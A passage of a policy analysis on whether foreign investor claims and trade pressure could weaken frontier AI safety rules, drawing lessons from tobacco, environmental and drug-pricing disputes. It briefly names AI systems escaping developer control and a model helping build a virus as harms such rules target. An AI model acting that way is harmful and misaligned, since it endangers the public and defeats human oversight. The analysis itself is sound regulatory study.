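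Finally, some governments removed the threat of investor claims against tobacco laws from new agreements. The text of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, published in November 2015, allowed governments to exclude tobacco control measures from such claims. *Protecting noncommunicable disease prevention policy in trade and investment agreements* (Thow, Garde and colleagues, 2022) counts at least three recent agreements with such exclusions. These exclusions can't explain much of the earlier change in behaviour, because they don't alter older treaties such as the one Philip Morris used against Australia. They also still let governments bring complaints about one another's tobacco laws.

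### What AI safety rules lack

Nobody in these cases could seriously deny that smoking kills people. The harms that frontier AI safety duties are mainly meant to prevent, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, are mostly still in the future, and experts disagree about how likely they are. A government defending a testing duty would have to show that the danger is real before it could argue that the duty is a reasonable response.

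The tobacco cases suggest that a government would not need to prove in advance that an AI safety rule works. Australia won at the WTO, although the evidence on plain packaging is still disputed. *Does Plain Packaging Regulation Reduce Smoking?* (2020) reports no significant effect on the share of Australians who smoke, and finds that smokers switched to cheaper cigarettes and smoked more of them. Its estimates include the effect of the larger health warnings introduced at the same time, so they can't isolate the effect of plain packaging.

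But officials may not accept the same uncertainty when regulating other products. In South Africa, a trade official defended plain packaging by arguing that nobody can know a policy's effects until it is introduced. Policymakers working on food labels felt they needed solid local evidence first. Milsom and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the low social standing of tobacco companies. AI developers are more like food companies, since most governments want their products and investment. An AI ministry may therefore ask for more evidence than a health ministry did for cigarettes, and it will have less evidence available.

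This is harder for frontier models because no treaty comparable to the tobacco convention commits most of the world's governments to specific duties for them. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no detailed testing requirements for such models. A country that adopted a testing duty today could cite similar laws elsewhere and the work of AI safety institutes, but it couldn't tell a tribunal that it was carrying out an agreed international obligation. A treaty would also give small countries a shared body of evidence, which may help them more than the legal argument because few of them could afford to evaluate frontier models themselves.

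The tobacco exclusions don't protect AI safety rules either, because they cover only tobacco. A legal defence fund would be much easier to copy than a treaty, since it needs only a willing donor, and it would be most useful to the first small country that a developer sued.

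## Environmental rules: what officials and statistics show

Investors have challenged enough environmental rules for researchers to look beyond individual disputes. Berge and Berger classified 133 of the 855 treaty claims they studied as environmental. Other researchers have interviewed officials in Canada, one of the countries that investors sue most often. The findings conflict, and even the best-known cases can be interpreted in more than one way.

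### Two disputed cases

In April 1997 the American chemical company Ethyl brought a NAFTA claim against Canada for US$251 million. Canada was about to ban the import and interprovincial trade of MMT, a manganese-based petrol additive. In July 1998 the government withdrew the ban, paid Ethyl about US$13 million and announced that the evidence did not show MMT to be harmful at low levels.

This became a standard example of regulatory chill, but Alberta, backed by other provinces, had also challenged the ban, complaining that it breached Canada's own agreement on internal trade. A domestic panel ruled in Alberta's favour in June 1998. Later that month, the NAFTA tribunal decided it could hear Ethyl's claim.

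Ethyl made a specific threat and the government knew about it, so the case passes two of the five tests. The timing doesn't help much, because the government lost twice in one month and gave way the next. On motive, a former senior adviser in the federal trade department said that the claim "really spooked officials", who came to expect that Canada would lose any challenge. The interview comes from research by the legal scholars Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott, summarised in IISD's *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*. The adviser's account is better evidence that the case made officials timid afterwards than that it caused the withdrawal.

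Berge and Berger note that Canada and the United States kept other bans on harmful chemicals while investors were suing over them. A NAFTA claim was therefore not always enough to end a ban, so the domestic ruling looks more important. But that ruling gave Canada no reason to pay Ethyl. Canada would probably have had to change the law anyway, and the NAFTA claim probably made the reversal more expensive and more complete.

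In Indonesia, a 1999 forestry law banned open-pit mining in protected forests, including areas where foreign companies already held contracts. Some of these companies reportedly threatened arbitration, and in 2004 the government exempted 13 companies from the ban. The environment minister had earlier said that closing the mines would expose Indonesia to compensation claims it couldn't pay. This shows that the cabinet was aware of the threat and is fairly good evidence that the threat motivated the exemptions. The timing is also consistent with that explanation. Berge and Berger call the link very plausible but accept that it is hard to establish.

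The main rival explanation is that Indonesia wanted the jobs and revenue, or thought it should honour contracts signed before the ban. Comparing companies that could go to arbitration with companies that couldn't would help test this. If the government exempted both groups equally, that would suggest the threats mattered less. Even without that comparison, the evidence for regulatory chill is stronger in Indonesia than in the Ethyl case, because no domestic ruling had gone against the law before the government backed down.

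Threats may work even where the legal basis is doubtful. Ghana allowed mining in protected forests, despite a 1996 moratorium, after American, Canadian and South African companies threatened claims. Neither Canada nor South Africa had an investment treaty in force with Ghana at the time, though the companies might have been able to use another country's treaty with Ghana. People close to the events said the government feared damage to its reputation among investors more than it feared losing.

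### What officials in Ontario described

Between 2011 and 2014, Van Harten and Scott interviewed 51 policy insiders, mainly in Ontario, to learn whether investor claims had changed how ministries checked proposals before adopting them. Most of the interviewees were current or former officials in environment and trade ministries.

A lawyer in one of Ontario's environment-related ministries said that trade questions began to arrive after the early 2000s. The lawyer now reviewed between one and four proposals a year for compliance with trade agreements, and singled out NAFTA's investment chapter as "the one that really bites". In another large province, a team of a dozen trade officials reviewed measures hundreds of times a year.

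Besides awards, the officials worried about the staff time that even a small claim takes up, and they didn't want to spend months on a rule that might never take effect. They disagreed about how large a payout had to be to worry them. Some described a C$15 million settlement as "pocket change", while a former environment official said that their ministry could not be responsible for imposing such a cost on the government.

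Political commitment could still override these concerns. In 2008 Ontario banned the cosmetic use of chemical pesticides, such as on lawns, despite the risk of a claim. Most interviewees who mentioned the ban doubted it would have passed without overwhelming public support. The chemical company Dow was meanwhile challenging a similar ban in Quebec, seeking only C$2 million plus costs. That is less than an average case costs to fight, so several observers suspected that Dow's real aim was to deter other provinces. Tienhaara found no sign that the challenge had this effect.

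Van Harten and Scott think it "safe to conclude" that investor claims lead to regulatory chill, but their interviews support a narrower conclusion. A legal review can improve a rule without weakening it, and their summary gives more detail about a ban that survived than about any ban that officials gave up. The interviews do explain why abandoned rules would be hard to find. A former minister expected civil servants to deal with legal risks before a proposal reached the minister's office. A former cabinet adviser said that the average minister would probably deny that any chill existed because they had never seen the proposals it affected, but that an honest government lawyer would admit it.

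### Regulators who had barely heard of the risk

Côté (2014), in *A Chilling Effect?*, studied the federal officials who write Canada's health, safety and environmental regulations. If investor claims had a chilling effect, regulations should have become weaker or less comprehensive after disputes, and officials should have had the claims in mind when drafting. Côté tested the first prediction on regulations adopted between 1998 and 2013, and the second through interviews and a survey.

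The evidence gave little support to either prediction. Regulations became stricter and more comprehensive over the period. Only 12% of regulators knew of any threatened investment dispute. Among those who knew about NAFTA investment disputes, 42% said this had no influence at all on how they developed regulations. When regulators thought about trade, they mostly thought of the World Trade Organization, and many couldn't tell one agreement from another.

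These results count against the idea that fear of investors pervades Canadian government. They don't rule out chill in particular cases, since regulation could have become stricter overall but still be weaker than it would have been without NAFTA. Most of the informed regulators were also outside the 42% who firmly dismissed the disputes, although the informed group was small.

The two Canadian studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because Côté mostly asked the people who draft rules, while Van Harten and Scott also spoke to the lawyers and trade officials who review the drafts. The studies also cover different levels of government. Tienhaara points out that an ordinary regulator may know nothing about investment treaties even if a specialist lawyer checks every proposal. Côté found more awareness of the treaties among the most senior officials and in agencies that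 investors had already challenged.

The regulators in Côté's study cared much more about matching American rules, which mostly led them to raise standards, for example on vehicle emissions. The same habit could lead them to lower standards if the United States weakened a rule. A Canadian AI regulator who did this to stay consistent with the United States would not be giving in to a threat, although the result might look the same from outside.

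### What the statistics show

Interviews in one country can't show how common chill is. In a 2019 working paper, Berge and Berger studied 112 countries that faced at least one investor claim between 1990 and 2017. They used a database from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization to count the environmental laws, regulations and policies each country issued every year, and tested whether a country issued fewer while claims against it were pending or in the year after it lost one.

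On average, environmental claims against states had no detectable effect on regulatory activity. The estimate for pending claims is quite precise, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes a fall of more than about 1.4% for each extra claim. The estimate for lost claims is much less informative, because the data include only about 15 country-years in which a state lost an environmental case.

The average hides a difference between countries. Berge and Berger combined two World Bank indicators into an index of regulatory capacity, which measures how well a government can develop and carry out policy. It runs from about −2 to 2. Leaving out the control variables, their model for environmental claims is

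ln(1 + R) = a + 0.0659 × P − 0.0655 × P × K

where

- R is the number of environmental measures a country issues in a year,
- a is the starting level for that country,
- P is the number of environmental claims pending against it, and
- K is its regulatory capacity.

Each extra claim therefore changes the left-hand side by 0.0659 − 0.0655K. This is positive for countries with low capacity, about zero when K is 1, and negative above that. For four countries that Berge and Berger use as illustrations, the formula gives these changes:

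| Country | Regulatory capacity | Change for each extra pending claim |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | −1.5 | +18% |
| Egypt | −0.8 | +13% |
| Spain | 1.5 | −3% |
| Canada | 1.8 | −5% |

The percentages apply to the number of measures plus one. Berge and Berger find regulatory chill only at capacity scores of about 1.5 or more. Seven countries averaged above that level over the whole period: Britain, Canada, Australia, Austria, Germany, the United States and Belgium.

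The finding held when outliers were given less influence and when bureaucratic capacity was measured in other ways. It disappeared when the analysis used the number of regulatory measures instead of its logarithm, which is a reason for caution. The peer-reviewed version, *Do Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases Influence Domestic Environmental Regulation?* (2021), again reports a more negative relationship in countries with capable bureaucracies.

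A bigger problem is what the data measure. A minor amendment counts as much as a major pollution law, so a government could weaken every rule it wrote without changing the total. Many of the environmental claims were against Spain and the Czech Republic over changes to renewable energy subsidies. Fear of such claims might stop a government from cutting support for clean power, but there is no obvious reason it would lead to fewer environmental rules. The study also covers only claims that investors filed, so it can't detect rules that a government dropped after a threat or because another country was being sued.

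### Why a capable bureaucracy might be more cautious

Berge and Berger suggest that a claim's effect on new rules depends on how news of it travels inside a government, so poor countries with few lawyers may not be the easiest to deter. In a well-coordinated government, the ministry defending the claim tells other ministries, whose lawyers then check their own draft rules for similar risks. Because investment treaties are vague, the lawyers often can't rule a risk out, which delays the drafts. In a poorly coordinated government, the environment ministry may never hear about the claim and so carry on as before.

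Other research supports the second half of this account. Berge and Berger cite interviews with officials in Nigeria, Turkey and Uzbekistan, who paid little attention to treaty risks although investors had sued all three countries several times. This inattention doesn't explain why countries with low capacity would regulate more when sued. Berge and Berger think poor coordination is probably responsible, but officials who don't know about a claim shouldn't change the number of rules they make because of it. Perhaps some of these governments were carrying out large economic reforms, which could produce both new rules and new claims.

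Legal capacity can also reduce chill. Van Harten and Scott found that ministries could resist pressure if they had political support and lawyers able to question the supposed risks throughout the policy process. The effect may depend on who employs the lawyers, because a government can have plenty of legal capacity with much of it working against the regulator. One expert on federal environmental regulation described "an army of trade lawyers" ready to attack other departments' proposals, partly because they believed in free trade.

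### Climate policy

In her 2017 article, Tienhaara predicted that fossil fuel companies would copy the tobacco industry by suing one government to delay action by others. Serious climate policy threatens their survival, so any delay helps them, and they have little public goodwill to lose. Some companies have more to lose. The engineering firm Bechtel, for example, dropped a claim against Bolivia after an international campaign against it. An AI developer that presents itself as responsible might likewise hesitate to sue over a safety rule.

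Some politicians have since said, or given reason to think, that treaties limited their plans. New Zealand banned new offshore oil exploration in 2018 but left existing permits alone. Its climate minister later said that a more aggressive plan "would have run afoul of investor-state settlements", as Energy Monitor reported in 2022. Ministers rarely admit this in public. His explanation is believable, although treaties are also a convenient excuse for a compromise. In 2025 a new government repealed the ban, which shows that a change of government can matter much more than a treaty.

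In France, the Canadian oil company Vermilion threatened a claim in 2017 over a bill to end oil and gas extraction by 2040. The government then changed the bill so that companies could renew existing permits. The threat was specific and the timing fits, but the companies already held permits and might also have had a case in the French courts. The evidence from Denmark is weaker because it is an outsider's interpretation. A former official of the Energy Charter Treaty's secretariat has suggested that Denmark chose 2050 as its end date for oil and gas production to avoid disputes with licence holders.

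The newest evidence is about claims and treaties more than government decisions. In March 2026, Tienhaara (2026) listed 18 fossil fuel investors or investor groups that had brought claims over environmental or climate policies since 2009. Three had filed in 2025 or 2026, and ten were still waiting for a result. Only the British oil company Rockhopper had won an award, worth €190 million plus interest, over Italy's ban on drilling near its coast. A review committee annulled that award, and Rockhopper has started the case again.

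These results make it hard to argue that climate policies usually lose in arbitration. Governments can still reasonably fear arbitration, since awards in mining and energy cases average $500–600 million. Campaigners say fossil fuel companies have claimed a total of $443.8 billion, according to Common Dreams' *As Fossil Fuel ISDS Claims Hit $443 Billion, Campaigners at COP31 Call* (2026). That total is a poor guide to what a climate law might cost, because investors often win much less than they claim and most fossil fuel disputes aren't about climate policy.

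Caution in drafting rules doesn't always protect a government from investor claims either. *ISDS vs. the Climate*, a campaign report (Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe, 2026), describes one of the 2025 claims, which concerns a British coal mine that the High Court had ruled against on climate grounds. Officials could not have prevented that judgment by drafting new rules more carefully.

Several governments have decided to change their treaties instead of their policies. Britain, the EU, France, Germany and the Netherlands have left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, or said they will, partly because it conflicts with their climate plans. Australia is renegotiating older treaties to remove or reform investor claims. In March 2026 Colombia's president said his country would withdraw from its investment treaties. These moves suggest that governments take the risk of investor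 claims seriously. But the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for twenty years after a country withdraws, so leaving it reduces that risk slowly.

### What to expect from AI regulators

If AI policy follows the same pattern, a government with many lawyers is the most likely to weaken a rule before any company complains. Its lawyers would ask for narrower definitions or more evidence, and a testing requirement might become guidance before a minister saw it. The engineers writing the rule might truthfully say that they had never thought about investment treaties. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare early drafts with later ones and interview the lawyers who reviewed them.

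A government with few lawyers is more likely to adopt the rule without noticing the risk. It would be more vulnerable later, if a developer threatened a large claim and nobody in the ministry could tell whether the developer was bluffing. Independent legal advice would help most at that point. A larger government would benefit more from giving the AI regulator its own trade lawyers, so that the regulator could answer the trade ministry's objections.

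Staff numbers alone could be misleading, because a government may have hundreds of trade lawyers but only a handful of people who understand frontier models. The lawyers could question whether a safety test was necessary, and nobody would have the technical knowledge to answer them. That combination may carry the greatest risk of regulatory chill, and it could easily arise in rich countries that have only recently begun to regulate AI.

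## Medicines: trade pressure on patents and prices

The drug industry resembles frontier AI more than any other industry that has fought foreign regulation. In both, a few companies spend heavily on research before they sell anything, and can then supply each extra customer cheaply. They earn much of their revenue in countries where foreign governments set the terms of sale. Tobacco companies had to find governments such as Honduras to complain about Australia's law, but the US Trade Representative (USTR), the office that runs American trade policy, has supported drug companies for decades.

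The main difference from AI is that most medicines disputes are about patents and prices, so they directly affect what a company earns. A duty to test a model would usually cost an AI developer a much smaller share of its revenue.

### Four disputes over patents

In late 1997 South Africa passed a law that let its health minister import patented medicines from countries where they were cheaper. The law was loosely worded, and companies feared that the minister could use it to set patents aside altogether. About 40 of them sued in February 1998. That spring the United States put South Africa on a watch list for intellectual property, and in June it held back new duty-free treatment for some South African exports. Congress then withheld some aid until the State Department reported on its own efforts to get the provision repealed or suspended.

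South Africa refused to repeal its medicines law, and the United States backed down. In June 1999 AIDS activists began disrupting the presidential campaign of Vice-President Al Gore, who had led talks with South Africa. The two governments reached an understanding in September, and the United States took South Africa off the watch list in December. In May 2000 President Clinton ordered officials not to press African countries to weaken laws that improved access to HIV medicines, provided they complied with WTO rules. The drug companies dropped their lawsuit in April 2001, about six weeks after the hearing opened.

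Although the companies lost, the provision did not take effect until 2003, so they gained more than five years. The lawsuit explains, at most, the delay up to 2001. President Thabo Mbeki's government, which questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, was also slow to provide the drugs.

Thailand went further and issued compulsory licences, which let a government make or import a patented drug without the owner's consent, normally for a fee. WTO rules allow this. Between November 2006 and January 2008 Thailand licensed two HIV drugs, a heart drug and several cancer drugs. In March 2007 the American company Abbott, which owned one of the HIV drugs, withdrew its applications to sell seven new medicines in Thailand. In April USTR moved the country to the stricter of its two watch lists. That summer the United States ended duty-free treatment for three Thai products, including gold jewellery, officially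 because exports had passed the programme's limits.

Thailand kept its licences, including the cancer licences that a new government reviewed in 2008. Abbott cut the price of its HIV drug to $1,000 per patient per year, less than half of what Thailand had been paying, and offered the same price to dozens of other countries. However, Thailand issued no licences for other drugs in the following decade. That could be anticipatory chill, or companies may have offered better prices to avoid another licence.

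Colombia's dispute was over imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the Swiss company Novartis sells as Glivec. In 2014 health groups asked the government to declare the drug a matter of public interest, the first step towards a compulsory licence. In April 2016 Colombian diplomats in Washington reported that a US Senate committee aide had warned them a licence could endanger American funding for Colombia's peace process, for which the Obama administration had proposed $450 million. Novartis also threatened a claim under Colombia's investment treaty with Switzerland. In June 2016 the health minister made the declaration but chose a price cut instead of a licence. The cut, of about 44%, came at the end of the year.

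The diplomats' letters, which leaked in May 2016, show that officials took the threat seriously, but not that the minister would otherwise have issued a licence. He had tried to negotiate a lower price first, and the patent was due to expire in 2018, so a licence would have been useful for only two years. The price cut also gave Colombia much of the saving it wanted. The threats probably helped dissuade Colombia from issuing a licence, but they didn't protect Novartis's price. They also didn't deter Colombia permanently, since it issued its first compulsory licence, for an HIV drug, in 2024.

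In 2013 the American company Eli Lilly instead brought an investor claim against Canada under NAFTA, for C$500 million. Canadian courts had invalidated its patents on two drugs, one for attention-deficit disorder and one for schizophrenia, because the company had not shown, when it applied for them, that the drugs would do what the patents promised. Lilly argued that the courts had changed the law dramatically. In March 2017 the tribunal unanimously disagreed and ordered Lilly to pay 75% of Canada's legal costs, about C$4.5 million.

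Three months later, in a case between two other companies, Canada's Supreme Court abolished the doctrine under which Lilly had lost its patents. Canada had already won the arbitration, so fear of having to pay Lilly can't explain the judgment, even if it looks like a delayed result of the pressure. The court relied on Canada's Patent Act, and Canadian lawyers had criticised the doctrine for years. Judges are also less susceptible to such pressure than ministers, since they don't have to find the money for an award.

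### The American argument about research costs

The newest disputes are about how much governments pay for drugs. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to act against countries whose low drug prices, in the administration's view, make Americans pay too large a share of the world's research costs. JETRO's *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), a report from Japan's trade promotion agency, describes a change in USTR's annual reports on trade barriers. In earlier editions, USTR mostly asked for fair, transparent purchasing and prompt payment. In the 2026 edition, it objects to the price levels themselves, in countries including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and many EU members.

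Part of this argument is sound. Developing a drug costs the same however many countries buy it, and a country benefits from the research whether or not it helped pay for it. So each government can hold down its own prices and hope that others fund the next drug. American officials say brand-name drugs cost 3.9 times as much in the United States as in Germany, according to *Germany in the Crosshairs* (2026), a client note from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. If every country paid German prices, companies would probably do less research.

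The claim that low German prices force Americans to pay more is weaker. A company with a patent already has reason to charge American buyers as much as it can, and a lower price in Germany doesn't let it charge them more. If Germany paid more, the company would earn more but would have no reason to cut its American prices unless American policy required it to. The campaign group Public Citizen adds that Germany's way of negotiating prices informed American efforts to lower drug costs, so USTR is attacking methods that Americans use or might want to use.

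The administration also wants companies to match their American prices to the lowest prices abroad, which it calls "most-favored-nation" pricing. Seventeen large companies have made concessions on American prices in return for tariff exemptions, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026). Price matching gives a company a reason to refuse a low price in Germany, because that price could pull down its much larger American revenue. It could also launch the drug late there, or agree to a high official price with a secret discount. OHE's *Germany's drug-pricing dilemma*, an analysis by health economists, concludes that current evidence doesn't settle which of these responses will dominate.

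### What Britain changed, and for what

Britain gave way first, on 1 December 2025, when it announced an agreement with the United States that changed two of the main ways it controls spending on medicines.

One change was to the cost-effectiveness limit used by NICE, England's medicines assessor. NICE compares a new drug's extra cost with the extra health it brings, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one is a year in full health). The agreement raised NICE's normal limit from £20,000–30,000 to £25,000–35,000 for each extra quality-adjusted life year. For a drug that gives a patient the equivalent of half a year in full health, the top of the range rose from £15,000 to £17,500.

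Britain also agreed that, from 2026, companies would pay the National Health Service (NHS) a rebate of no more than 15% on sales of newer branded medicines. The rate had reached about 23% in 2025. Britain promised to pay 25% more for new medicines after discounts, and to raise spending on them from 0.3% to 0.6% of national income over ten years.

In return, the United States promised to exempt British medicines from its planned drug tariffs, and not to open a Section 301 case over British drug prices during Trump's term. In April 2026 the United States set a default tariff of 100% on patented medicines. JETRO reports that British products face a 10% tariff, which will fall to zero once Britain has met certain conditions. As of July 2026 no other country had made a pricing agreement of this kind.

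This is the clearest case in which a government weakened a rule under tariff pressure, because both governments put the price changes and the tariff relief in the same deal. Britain also faced pressure from drug companies, which had complained about the rebate for years, and in September 2025 the American company Merck cancelled a £1 billion research centre in London. Ministers also argued that patients would get new treatments sooner. Britain might have lowered the rebate without any tariff threat, but it seems less likely that it would have promised another government to pay 25% more.

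A higher limit may also harm patients in a way that is hard to see. In 2015 health economists at the University of York estimated that ordinary NHS spending produced a year in full health for about £13,000. If the NHS pays £35,000 from its existing budget for a new drug that provides one such year, other patients lose about 2.7 years in full health. The estimate is old and drug companies dispute it, but it is a reason to doubt that a higher limit is simply good for patients.

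### Germany, still under investigation

Germany was trying to spend less when the United States opened its case. Its public health insurers faced a shortfall of several billion euros, and in 2026 the health ministry drafted a law with a new rebate on patented medicines. The rebate would be 3.5% in the first half of 2027. After that, the rate would follow a formula, which JETRO describes and which can be written as

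rebate rate = (S − T) / I

where

- S is what the insurers actually spend on all medicines,
- T is their spending target, and
- I is the sales of patented medicines.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the target is €60 billion and sales of patented medicines are €25 billion. If the insurers spend €62 billion, the rebate is 2/25, or 8%. If they spend €65 billion, it is 20%. Industry estimates suggested the real rebate could reach that level by 2030, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. The companies would have to cover the whole overspend, even if other medicines had caused it, and couldn't know the rate in advance.

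On 18 June 2026, USTR opened a Section 301 investigation, which can lead to tariffs, after what it called months of discussions with Germany (USTR 2026). Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said he was particularly concerned that Germany was rushing through the new law. The investigation also covers an older rule that requires companies to accept a 9% discount and pay extra administrative costs if they want to keep their German prices secret. Companies value this secrecy because many other countries refer to German prices when setting their own.

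American officials presented Britain as the model. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that Germany "should follow suit", according to the announcement reproduced by Regfollower. Germany's health minister, Nina Warken, replied that the country couldn't pay more, The Citizen reported in *US opens trade probe against Germany over pharma pricing* (2026).

Germany's parliament approved the reform on 10 July, about three weeks after the case opened. The approved version dropped the variable rebate, which USTR had criticised by name, but still made companies pay more by raising the existing fixed rebate.

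The American threat may have helped to defeat the variable rebate, but the proposal was already failing. The trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology noted that opposition within Germany was already broad and that, according to credible reports, the coalition was already considering whether to abandon the rebate or change it heavily. The threat was specific, German ministers knew about it, and the change came soon afterwards. But no published evidence shows that the threat had a larger effect, and it clearly didn't stop Germany from cutting costs.

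After the reform was approved, USTR kept negotiating with Germany about its pricing rules and the recent changes, according to a client alert from the law firm Covington. On 14 July Greer confirmed in an interview that other countries would also face tariffs unless they agreed to pay more, and said that talks with France had begun. The law firm Clifford Chance expects the case to influence pricing discussions in several countries (*Innovative pharma pricing beyond Germany*, 2026). If France postpones a price cut while it waits to see what happens to Germany, that would be an example of precedential chill.

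By the 10 August deadline for comments, drug companies had backed the investigation and a submission from Harvard University had attacked the American reasoning, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Harvard zerlegt Zollargumente, Pharmakonzerne unterstützen Trumps Pläne* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, welcomed the case in *U.S. Chamber Welcomes Section 301 Investigation into German Drug Pricing*, but said the goal should be German reforms rather than new tariffs, which would harm the American economy.

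USTR scheduled a public hearing for 22 September. In late October, Jeffrey Gerrish, a former American trade official, was still arguing for the investigation and for extending the approach to other countries in *Section 301 and Germany's Drug Pricing* (Gerrish, 2026). Two days later, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Drug pricing in Germany in the crosshairs of the United States*, an analysis from the German research institute SWP, still described tariffs on German exports as a possible eventual outcome of the case. Germany has kept its savings so far, but it has not yet had to choose between them and an actual tariff.

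### Why some governments held out

Dependence on the American market doesn't explain the results by itself. Germany passed its reform even though it had large medicine sales to the United States at risk. These were worth $17 billion in 2024, according to Funcas' *U.S. Pharmaceutical Protectionism* (2025), and made up about 23% of its drug exports, according to CIJ Europe's *Trade tensions push up Medicine prices, German pharmaceutical sector faces uncertainty* (2025).

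EU membership probably helped Germany. A 2025 agreement between the EU and the United States caps most tariffs on European goods at 15%, so Germany already had some of the protection that Britain got by accepting higher drug prices. JETRO points out that a tariff over German drug prices might breach that cap, and that the Trump administration had not yet imposed a tariff on an individual EU member. The administration could still try, since one anonymous official claimed that trade agreements with the EU don't apply to its member states. Other officials suggested an EU-wide tariff on the products that matter most to Germany, which might turn other members against Germany or unite them behind it.

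Public attention mattered most in South Africa, where it made the US position embarrassing for an American presidential candidate. Thailand also had the support of international health campaigners. The British agreement was about rebate rates and cost-effectiveness limits, which are much harder to campaign on than dying patients. American voters are also less likely to object this time, because the administration presents higher foreign prices as a way to lower their own. Another American retreat like the one in 1999 may therefore not come soon.

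The cost of yielding also differed by country. If Germany had given up its savings on medicines, its insurers would have had to find the money at once. Britain could spread its concession over ten years. Colombia reached a compromise that still saved money, and Thailand would have had to pay full price for drugs it had promised to patients. In each dispute, a health ministry that wanted to resist could at least tell the finance ministry what giving in would cost.

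An AI regulator would usually have no such figure. Dropping a duty to test frontier models doesn't raise government spending this year, and the harm it might have prevented may never happen, or may happen years later in another country. The finance ministry would probably side with exporters who fear tariffs. This makes AI safety duties easier to trade away than drug savings, even though companies have less reason to fight them. A government can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what it would accept in place of a disputed duty, as Germany did when it swapped a variable rebate for a fixed one. For a testing duty, that might mean accepting a test another country's regulator has already carried out, provided its own regulator can see the results.

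## Could a foreign AI developer sue over a safety rule?

No investor is publicly known to have filed a treaty claim over an AI safety rule. An American developer would usually have no treaty to sue under, because the United States has no agreement allowing such claims with the EU as a whole, Britain, Japan or Australia, and no longer has one with Canada. The main exception is South Korea, which has its own AI law.

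### What a claimant has to prove

The claimant must be a qualifying investor, which normally means a citizen of the other treaty country or a company incorporated there. Shareholders can often qualify too, so the funds that own a developer can threaten to sue while the developer stays out of the dispute.

The investor must also own a protected investment in the country it is suing. Treaties usually list subsidiaries, shares, property, licences, contracts and intellectual property as investments. A developer that serves foreign customers from data centres in the United States may own little abroad except a sales office. If it rents computing power from a local data centre, the centre belongs to someone else. Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are valuable trade secrets, but weights stored in California are not obviously an investment in Korea. In 2013 a NAFTA tribunal dismissed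 claims by Apotex, a Canadian drug maker that exported to the United States, partly because it held that the company's applications for American marketing approval were not investments there.

A treaty that allows investor claims must be in force between the two countries, and the government must have breached it. The investor must also show that the breach caused a loss and how large the loss was.

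Most American developers would have no claim because no investment treaty covers them. Where a treaty does apply, a claim over a general safety duty would most likely fail because such a duty doesn't breach the treaty. If the developer has few local assets, its claim might be dismissed before a tribunal considers whether there was a breach.

### Which governments an American developer could sue

| Regulator | Direct claim by a US developer? | Basis |
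|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | US–Korea trade agreement, in force since 2012 |
| Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Slovakia | Yes, over national measures | Investment treaties mostly signed in the 1990s |
| European Commission | No | No US investment treaty with the EU |
| Canada | No | NAFTA's successor allows no investor claims between the two countries |
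| Britain, Japan | No | No treaty with investor claims |
| Australia | No | The 2005 trade agreement left them out |
| Brazil | No | Brazil has never ratified a treaty with investor–state arbitration |

An American developer could no longer bring a claim like Eli Lilly's against a new Canadian AI law. NAFTA ended in July 2020, and investors with older investments could bring claims under it only until 30 June 2023.

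A developer might get around the lack of a treaty by owning its local business through a subsidiary in a third country. Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada all belong to the CPTPP, a trade agreement that allows investor claims between most of its members. If an American developer's Japanese company owned its British one, the Japanese company might be able to sue Britain. Britain could refuse protection if the Japanese company were American-controlled and had no substantial business in Japan or another member country. The developer would also have to set up this structure before the dispute was foreseeable, which Philip Morris failed to do with its Hong Kong company.

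Foreign shareholders may have an easier route, because they don't need to restructure anything. The CPTPP protects investments that an investor owns indirectly, so SoftBank, a Japanese company and a large investor in OpenAI, could at least argue that a British order against OpenAI had harmed its own investment in Britain. Nobody has tested this argument for an AI company, and a minority shareholder several companies removed from the British business would have trouble proving its loss. Still, the risk of a claim is greater than it would appear from checking only for a treaty with the United States.

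These routes are much weaker inside the EU. Several American developers run their European business from Ireland, which has no bilateral investment treaties in force. Even a subsidiary in a member state with many treaties could not rely on one against another member state. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that arbitration clauses in treaties between members are incompatible with EU law, and in 2020 most members agreed to end those treaties.

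### Why it matters that the Commission enforces the AI Act

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. If it ordered an American model off the market, the order would be an act of the EU, and the developer would have no investment treaty to use against the EU.

The developer might try suing Poland instead, since it would also lose Polish customers because of the order. Poland could reply that it had made no decision. In *Electrabel v. Hungary*, a 2012 energy case, the tribunal held that Hungary was not responsible for complying with a binding Commission decision. But the EU was a party to the treaty in that case and is not a party to the American treaty with Poland, so a tribunal might treat Poland differently. A claim would be more realistic if a Polish authority had made its own decision, for instance about a high-risk AI system that national regulators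 supervise.

The developer could still challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which can annul an order, cancel or reduce a fine, and award damages, though only for sufficiently serious breaches. Fear of investor claims is therefore a poor explanation for any delay in enforcing the Act's frontier duties. If foreign pressure is responsible, it is much more likely to come from tariffs or from companies' threats to withhold products.

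### An invented claim over a banned model

In this invented example, a country has a treaty with the United States worded like the US–Korea agreement, and its AI law requires a risk assessment for frontier models. The regulator finds that an American developer's newest model gives usable help with making a dangerous virus, and orders the model off the market. The developer's older models stay on sale. The order lasts 15 months, and the value of the developer's local subsidiary falls from $800 million to $500 million.

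The developer would argue that the ban is indirect expropriation, because the newest model's local business is worth nothing while the ban lasts. The state would answer that the investment is the whole subsidiary, which has lost 37.5% of its value but is still trading. Tribunals usually require a much larger loss, so the state should win this argument.

A company with only one model would have a stronger case. A fall in its subsidiary's value from 800 to 40, or 95%, could meet the usual standard for economic loss. But under the US–Korea agreement, non-discriminatory regulation to protect public welfare, including safety, is not indirect expropriation except in rare circumstances. The developer would have to show that the ban was extremely severe or disproportionate, perhaps because a filter on biology questions would have solved the problem, or that it was discriminatory because a domestic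 model had failed the same test and stayed on sale.

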